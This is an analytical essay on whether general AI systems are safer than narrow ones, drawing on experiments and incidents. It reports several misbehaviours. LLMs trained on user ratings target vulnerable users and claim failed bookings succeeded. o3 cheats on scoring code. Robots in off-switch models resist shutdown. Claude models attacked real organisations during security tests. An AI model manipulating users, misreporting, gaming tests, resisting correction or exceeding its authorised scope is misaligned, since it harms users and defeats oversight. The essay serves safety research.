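Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effects on users' feelings in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to an LLM, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The system flagged posts that showed at least four of these signs, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

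For a week, some participants saw flagged posts much lower in their feeds and others saw more of them near the top. Control groups kept X's usual order.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth are small, and each could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare them with about three years of the recent rise in hostility between the parties. The effects on anger had faded by the survey after the experiment. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, and the researchers found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. According to Northeastern University, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said they moved posts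 without removing any, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

This experiment also has X's ranker as a narrow baseline, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But the treatments add an LLM to that ranker and also change the goal, so comparing them with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the LLM. Comparing the two treatments with each other is more revealing, because both used the same LLM to identify hostile posts. Demoting those posts made people warmer towards their opponents and promoting them made people colder, so in this case the objective determined whether the general model helped or harmed.

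### Did X's Grok-based ranker change the objective?

X tried nearly the opposite in January 2026, when it announced a ranker based on Grok's design. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company removed every hand-engineered feature, so the model now learns from users' past activity without engineers choosing which signals matter.

X replaced the model but kept much the same objective, scoring posts by adding up predicted user reactions. The Knight First Amendment Institute described the 2023 version as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm, and CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that the new one also scores posts by the reactions it expects from users. X has adjusted the weights, however. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives the weight for a reported post as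 about −369 in 2023 and −234 in August 2026.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of what the new model did to the feed. LexisNexis carries complaints from users across the political spectrum that their posts reached fewer people or that low-quality content had become more common. This is weak evidence, because people who lose an audience have more reason to complain than people who gain one. Milli, Gauthier, Epstein and their colleagues all collected their data before the switch. The 90% fall in ragebait claimed by Bier came from a later change to one weight.

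A better predictor with the same objective could make the feed better or worse for users. It might distinguish angry replies from friendly ones and use the difference to show people more of what they like. It might also get better at finding posts that people can't resist arguing with, since the formula rewards both kinds of reply. X could test this by running the old and new models for randomly chosen users, with the same formula weights, and asking them about the posts they saw, as Milli and colleagues did. This test would still compare one narrow system with another.

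### Language models in nuclear crises

In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested general models in a much more dangerous job. He had leading LLMs play the heads of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games.

That is alarming if it reflects how the models would behave with real authority. But the study has no narrow baseline and no human players in the same scenarios, so it can't show that general models are more dangerous than the alternatives. The high figure could come from the models or from the game. Suppose a game involves 30 decisions, and a program with no strategy at all picks a nuclear option one time in ten. The chance of at least one nuclear strike is then:

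1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

A per-game figure can therefore look extreme even when each decision rarely leads to a strike. Also, if a game rewards territory and penalizes nuclear use only lightly, a Q-learner trained on that score might launch every time, and so might a human player who wanted to win. Players also know that nobody will die, and an LLM may treat the scenario as fiction.

The result would be much easier to interpret with three more sets of games: one played by a simple rule, such as matching the opponent's last move, one by a narrow program trained on the game's score, and one by military officers or officials. Researchers could also use Tran and Yu's method by copying a crisis at a tense moment, making one side escalate or back down, and comparing how each kind of player responds. This would test whether the models act on their threats, which matters because most of the LLM sellers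 that wrote about price wars never started one.

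## Does understanding what people meant make a general system safer?

The LLMs that set prices and ranked feeds pursued whatever objective people gave them. A supporter of general systems can reply that this leaves out those systems' main advantage, their ability to understand what people meant. A feed ranker has no information about what its score is for, but an LLM can often infer an instruction's purpose, notice that following it literally would defeat that purpose, and ask.

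Understanding what people meant makes a general system safer when an instruction is merely incomplete. It helps much less when developers have trained the model on a flawed score, because the training can reward behaviour that the model would describe as unwanted.

### The literal genie

People feared that machines would take instructions too literally before LLMs existed. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. The device can satisfy the request by throwing her out of the building.

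Adding conditions doesn't solve the problem. If the user also asks for her to survive, she may survive with terrible burns. The device has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids any future in which someone presses the button. In one version, a flaming beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

Firefighters wouldn't need these conditions, because they already know why people want their mothers out of burning buildings. The argument for general systems is that an LLM has learned much of the same background knowledge from text, including wishes so obvious that nobody states them.

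OpenAI (2025) gives an everyday example in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI's remedy is for the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. A simple rule for when to ask would be:

ask if: chance of misreading × cost of acting on the misreading > cost of asking

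If there is a 2% chance that the user wants the files, and losing them would cost $2,000, deleting them has an expected cost of $40, while asking first takes a few seconds. An ordinary clean-up program can ask for confirmation too, but it can't tell old screenshots from the only copy of a thesis, so it has to ask about both or neither.

### Whose intent?

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec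 Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants.

Understanding what people meant doesn't settle whose intent counts. Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a social network asks a model for posts that will get as many replies as possible, the model may understand the network perfectly and still produce the angry feed that users don't want. The values of harm minimization and care partly address this because they cover people other than whoever gives the instruction. OpenAI has also committed to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

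OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the aim described in the Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A model that learned from them might still handle hard cases badly.

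### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger gave the main objection its name in 2013. He was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised. Bensinger agreed that a highly intelligent system would understand what its makers meant, and would even know that they would regret the objective they had given it. But he argued that the objective would determine what the system did with this knowledge, and if the objective didn't refer to its makers' intentions, their regret wouldn't matter.

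MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point with an example about people. Evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. People who learn this don't conclude that contraception is wrong. They understand the process that shaped them without adopting its "goal".

Bensinger argued that programmers who wanted to give a system the objective "do what we mean" would have to write it into an early version, which wouldn't yet understand enough to interpret it. They couldn't use the finished system's understanding, because that system wouldn't exist yet.

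LLM developers train a model to behave in a certain way only after it has learned most of what it knows about people's wishes from predicting text, so they can describe the behaviour they want in plain English. This removes much of Bensinger's difficulty about the starting point, but his distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it still applies. The later training still affects how much the model's behaviour depends on that knowledge, and it usually relies on a score.

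### Did language models refute the early fears?

Matthew Barnett reopened the question after GPT-4 came out. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three things that people often confuse:

- **Understanding:** the system has an accurate model of what people value.
- **Specification:** people have a usable function that tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
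- **Motivation:** the system acts to bring about the good outcomes.

Barnett argues that specifying what people want from an AI is easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic. They had often presented specification as a hard problem in itself. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares said that the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, was a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 usually does what people intend, and anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

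Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. The MIRI side did concede that it was surprised AI had become this good with language so early.

Another reply compared GPT-4 to a telephone. A programmer could also write a short program that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks telephones solve alignment. Critics pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

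The most useful reply for interpreting later experiments is that as a model learns more about the world, the goal "give people good advice" becomes easier for training to find, but so does "give advice that people will rate highly". If both goals earn the same score in training, the model's better understanding doesn't favour the first one. Which goal training selects depends on which is easier to learn.

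Barnett seems right about specification, at least for ordinary situations. Developers can now ask for good judgement in plain English instead of listing everything people value, which is a real advance. His critics are right that this doesn't settle what motivates a model. One commenter suggested that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the real question is whether they would still care under much stronger optimization. Researchers can partly test this by training a well-behaved general model on a proxy.

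### Models that learned to please

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this test. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that previously kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

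GPT-4o hadn't become narrower or lost its knowledge of what good advice looks like. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had isolated the effect of such ratings in a controlled experiment the year before, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM that its developer had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, collected the users' ratings, and trained it to produce more of the replies that users liked. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error.

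When every user gave ratings that the model could exploit, it was encouraging users' harmful plans and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the therapy users give such ratings. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

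Some invented ratings show why training leads to this. Suppose users rate replies from 0 to 1:

| What the model does | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from the rest (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.794 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.802 |

Targeting gets the best score, so a strong enough optimizer will tend to find it. But it raises the average score by only 1%, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

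The obvious fixes were unreliable. Adding safety examples improved the model's results on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

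The model's knowledge of what people need did not stop it from giving harmful advice. When the researchers let it reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but it shows that a model can describe nearly any behaviour that training has rewarded as being in people's interests.

All the users in this experiment were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings, in which a harmful action reliably leads to a good experience, is unrealistic. The result about the 2% is more robust, because it requires only that a few real users reward bad advice.

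### Training to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a more commercial proxy. They had two small LLMs, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two versions.

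The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another LLM checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
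| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models wrote these messages under instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article gave the death toll as at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Overall, nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse.

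The effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is a win rate 6.3 points above an even split, and the deception figure is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods. The summary's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

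The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, where its misleading posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. But Llama's misleading posts became less common in the same task, so training for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, which suggests that some of the damage came from the extra training itself rather than the pursuit of sales.

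Simulated audiences might not respond as people do, but El and Zou checked one result with human participants. The participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which is close to the simulated result. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to do this kind of training.

Even after training, the checker flagged nothing as misleading in more than 92% of the messages in every row of the table. The models' earlier training seems to have kept most of their output honest. A program without that earlier training that assembled messages purely to win would have no tendency toward honesty.

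### Cheating that a model can describe

The CoastRunners boat circled for points without any concept of a race. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research group that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, describes LLMs that game their scores even though they can explain why the result is unwanted.

In one test, METR asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the program's output. The model's code found that answer and returned it, and also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

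How often this happened depended heavily on the test. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Across the whole second set, reward hacking was at least 43 times as common as in the first, perhaps because the model could read the scoring code there. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

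A more innocent explanation is that a model might treat such a task as a puzzle in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions fit what users wanted. METR also concedes that models could probably recognise its real-world scenario as a test. But human programmers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

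#### Measurements from 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause by building eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work. If it leaves out the link for 50% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 40%. In another, the agent is a few sales short of its target and can reach it by recording an invalid sale.

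Every leading model in the study gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. Letting a model give up on an impossible task, or telling it not to use a particular trick, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and coding problems that were scored automatically. The second model gamed its scores more often in all four pairs, with increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models carry over habits from the kind of task they trained on.

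These pairs are unusually informative because both models in a pair are general, and they differ mainly in how much they were trained on scores. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. This is less of a problem in the simplest settings, where cheating takes almost no skill.

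### Breadth or the objective?

The experiments with general models suggest that the objective is the main problem. OpenAI, Williams and colleagues, and El and Zou all started with models that behaved reasonably well. After training on approval or sales, the models behaved worse without becoming any narrower. A feed ranker trained on engagement understands far less but goes wrong in a similar way, so a flawed score can cause harm in both narrow and general systems.

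The harm a fixed score does still depends on what it leaves out. User ratings and sales figures leave out a great deal. An automatic test of a program leaves out less, but o3 could still exploit what was missing.

The METR results are also evidence about whether later instructions can correct a flawed training score. Anyone using o3 could revise its objective by telling it in plain English what they wanted, but when METR told it not to cheat, it mostly planned to cheat anyway. An LLM that takes new instructions can therefore keep habits from a fixed training score that its users never see and can't change.

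A system's breadth affects the form its harm takes. The CoastRunners agent learned one trick in one game, whereas an LLM can find a loophole in a scoring program it has never seen. The therapist model used its understanding of people to identify those who would reward bad advice. A narrow recommender can also learn what each user responds to, but it can't invent a reassuring argument for each of them.

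The same breadth makes some of the cheating easier to catch. The boat's software had no way to report that it was ignoring the race, while o3 often described its plan in its code or written reasoning. METR and OpenAI used another model to search that reasoning for signs of cheating, and people who read the flagged examples confirmed that they were cheating. METR warns developers against simply punishing a model whenever such a monitor catches it, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the score and then fixing that flaw.

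## Are general systems easier to correct, or better at resisting correction?

Finding the flaw in a system's score helps only if people can still correct the system, by stopping it or changing what it does. Most narrow systems can't prevent this, but they keep doing the wrong thing until somebody steps in. A general system will often change course when a user tells it to, but it also has more ways to resist correction, and training that changes one of its behaviours can change others.

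### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. In the model, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

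Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, who knows which. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

- **Acting:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one

Waiting is best because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. But the robot has to treat the human's decision as information. If it assumed that the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −2.5, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

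A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 has nothing to learn from the human. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, it also has something to lose:

| Robot's belief about the action | Act | Switch off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| +10 or −20, equally likely | −5 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |

The certain robot would disable its switch to avoid losing that one point, but the uncertain robot would still wait unless the human was wrong more than a third of the time.

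This calculation doesn't include breadth of ability. The certain robot has a fixed objective because it doesn't question its score, and that alone gives it a reason to resist correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Deferring isn't always right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't.

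### Where deference breaks down

A machine that learns about people's preferences becomes less uncertain, and so has less reason to defer. The worked example shows where the change comes if the human errs one time in ten:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Act | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −0.9 | Switch off (0) |
| 50% | −5 | 3.5 | Wait |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 | Wait |
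| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Act |

Above about 95% confidence, the robot does better by bypassing the human. The alignment website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Bypassing the human is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, because the human's mistakes would then do more damage than the robot's, but it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

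Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, so a general system would probably lose more usefulness than a narrow one if designers kept it deferential this way. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide whether to act.

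#### A machine with a mistaken model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more damaging objection, that uncertainty helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Suppose a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the action is worth either +10 or +20, when the true values are +10 and −20. The robot is still uncertain, but it thinks the action is good either way. If it expects the human to err one time in ten, it values acting at 15 and waiting for the human to decide at 13.5, so it acts.

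In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on what the human wants, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A faulty machine takes the action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, and can never gain more than 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

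Forcing the machine to obey does help. If programmers write the shutdown response directly into the code, the human can come out ahead, with an average gain of 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid situations where the command works will avoid them. Carey tries two ways to remove this incentive:

- Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down, so it never does anything useful.
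- Compensating the machine for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the command costs the machine a little. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as freeing some computing power, the machine avoids it.

Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. Engineers would build a small shutdown module, verify its code, and design the rest of the system so that it has no reason to remove the module, even if the programmers made large mistakes elsewhere. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

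It is unclear how much of this applies to LLMs. The robot in the game calculates the value of each option from an explicit list of what people might want. Developers don't build LLMs that way, so an LLM that expresses uncertainty about its user's wishes won't necessarily defer as the robot does.

### Systems that can't block their switch

Supporters of narrow systems can reply that most of these systems lack the robot's first option. AlphaGo has no uncertainty about its objective, but its only actions are moves on a board. This limit on its actions is in one way a better protection than deference, because it works even if the system's objective and beliefs are completely wrong. It comes close to what Carey wants from a shutdown module.

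Some simple learning methods also give a system no reason to avoid interruption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as if the system will always act optimally afterwards. In effect, this ignores the possibility that people will change the system's behaviour. Researchers have built variants of other popular algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruptions either. This property comes from the learning method, not from narrowness. A warehouse robot that could only move boxes might still learn to avoid the aisle where people tend to stop it, if it were trained by a different method.

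A system that can't resist being shut down may also lack an off switch. Ukraine's drones without radio links didn't resist correction, but before launch their users had given up the means of correcting them in flight.

### Correcting systems in practice

Engineers correct a narrow system by changing a weight, a limit or some code, or by retraining it. These changes can be quick and precise, and engineers can check them by testing one task. But someone has to notice the problem in time and want to fix it. X was slow to change its reply predictor, and Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes.

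People can correct a general system in the same ways, and they can also tell it what to do differently.

| | Editing a narrow system | Retraining a general system | Instructing a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The operator's engineers | Usually the developer | Anyone using it |
| Time needed | Minutes for a weight or limit | Usually much longer | Seconds |
| What it changes | Every copy that gets the update | Every copy of the new version | One conversation or application |
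| How it tends to fail | Nobody notices in time, or wants to act | Other behaviour changes too | The model doesn't follow the instruction |

The ability to take instructions is an advantage for the people a system affects. A user who dislikes an LLM's answer can ask for another, while a feed ranker's user has to hope that the company changes its formula. Instructions are less dependable than edits, though. GPT-5.2 responded to a change of objective in the pricing game, but o3 usually planned to cheat despite METR's instruction. Instructions also usually come from the system's user, so they may not protect the other people it affects.

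### When one bad habit spreads

Retraining a general model is riskier than changing a number in a formula, because the effects can spread to unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this that they called emergent misalignment, which Nadaf (2026) summarises in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned an LLM on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

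When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seemed to learn from both the code and the apparent intention behind it.

Only a general system can fail in this way. A chess program trained on bad moves will play bad chess, but it has no other behaviour for the training to spoil.

#### Why does it spread?

One explanation is that the model learns to imitate a certain type of person. If whoever wrote the training examples seems careless or malicious, the model may start to answer everything as that type of person would. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized LLM. The model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Its internal activity differed between the two readings in a similar way across four unrelated subjects, even though nobody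 had yet trained the model to misbehave.

Nadaf then blocked that pattern while training a model on bad examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation. They find that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona, and that no single "misalignment direction" carries over from one misaligned model to another. In their experiments, a question was more likely to get an evil answer if the original model represented it as similar to the bad training examples. The average correlation between a question's distance from those examples and evil answers was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil answers always decreased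 as distance increased.

The two accounts disagree about the cause, but both trace the spread to something researchers can measure before the harmful training starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also find in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. Developers might therefore be able to check in advance where training is likely to do damage.

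#### How robust is the effect, and can developers undo it?

Nadaf's training runs on flawed code didn't reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Models trained on the plain version gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did reproduce emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The basic effect seems real, since several groups have now produced it, but its size in any one experiment is weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary training.

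Research on reversing misalignment is more discouraging. Earlier work suggested that a little training on good examples quickly restores a misaligned model, but Rao and colleagues found that this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a model's weights after the harmful training, and none removed the problem. Blocking the pattern during training worked, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less general damage, and found no strong examples.

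### Claude's attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

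- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
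- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

A narrow hacking program pointed at the wrong address could also have attacked a real company, but it couldn't have done what Mythos 5 did to register on PyPI. Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

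Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, treated the three cases known in July as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion because it gave them a justification for continuing. It also calls their behaviour reckless because they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

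#### Would better information have stopped them?

Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents, after changing the evidence they saw. These reruns are the closest thing to a test of whether people could have corrected the models with words. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. As the evidence that the network was real grew stronger, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily, but it stopped its attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued in most of the reruns.

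These general models responded to information, which a feed ranker or an order router could not have done, but one of them needed near certainty before it stopped. Nobody intervened during the original runs, so the incidents don't show how the models would have responded to a direct order to stop. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

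People were also slow to notice. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records of model activity missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January and came to light in August. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the network as simulated. A fixed limit on a trading account is a much cruder safeguard, but it doesn't depend on judging a program's reasoning.

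Retraining seems to have helped. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. If that holds up, good behaviour can also spread from one setting to another, and developers wouldn't have to correct a general model one situation at a time.

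In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute enabled internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That is plausible for these particular attacks. But Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how severe the problem was, so the company has limited grounds for confidence about situations it hasn't tested.

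### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made its monitoring look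 weaker than the published evidence did.

This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They had little reason to be harsher than the evidence justified, so their criticism of the safeguards deserves weight.

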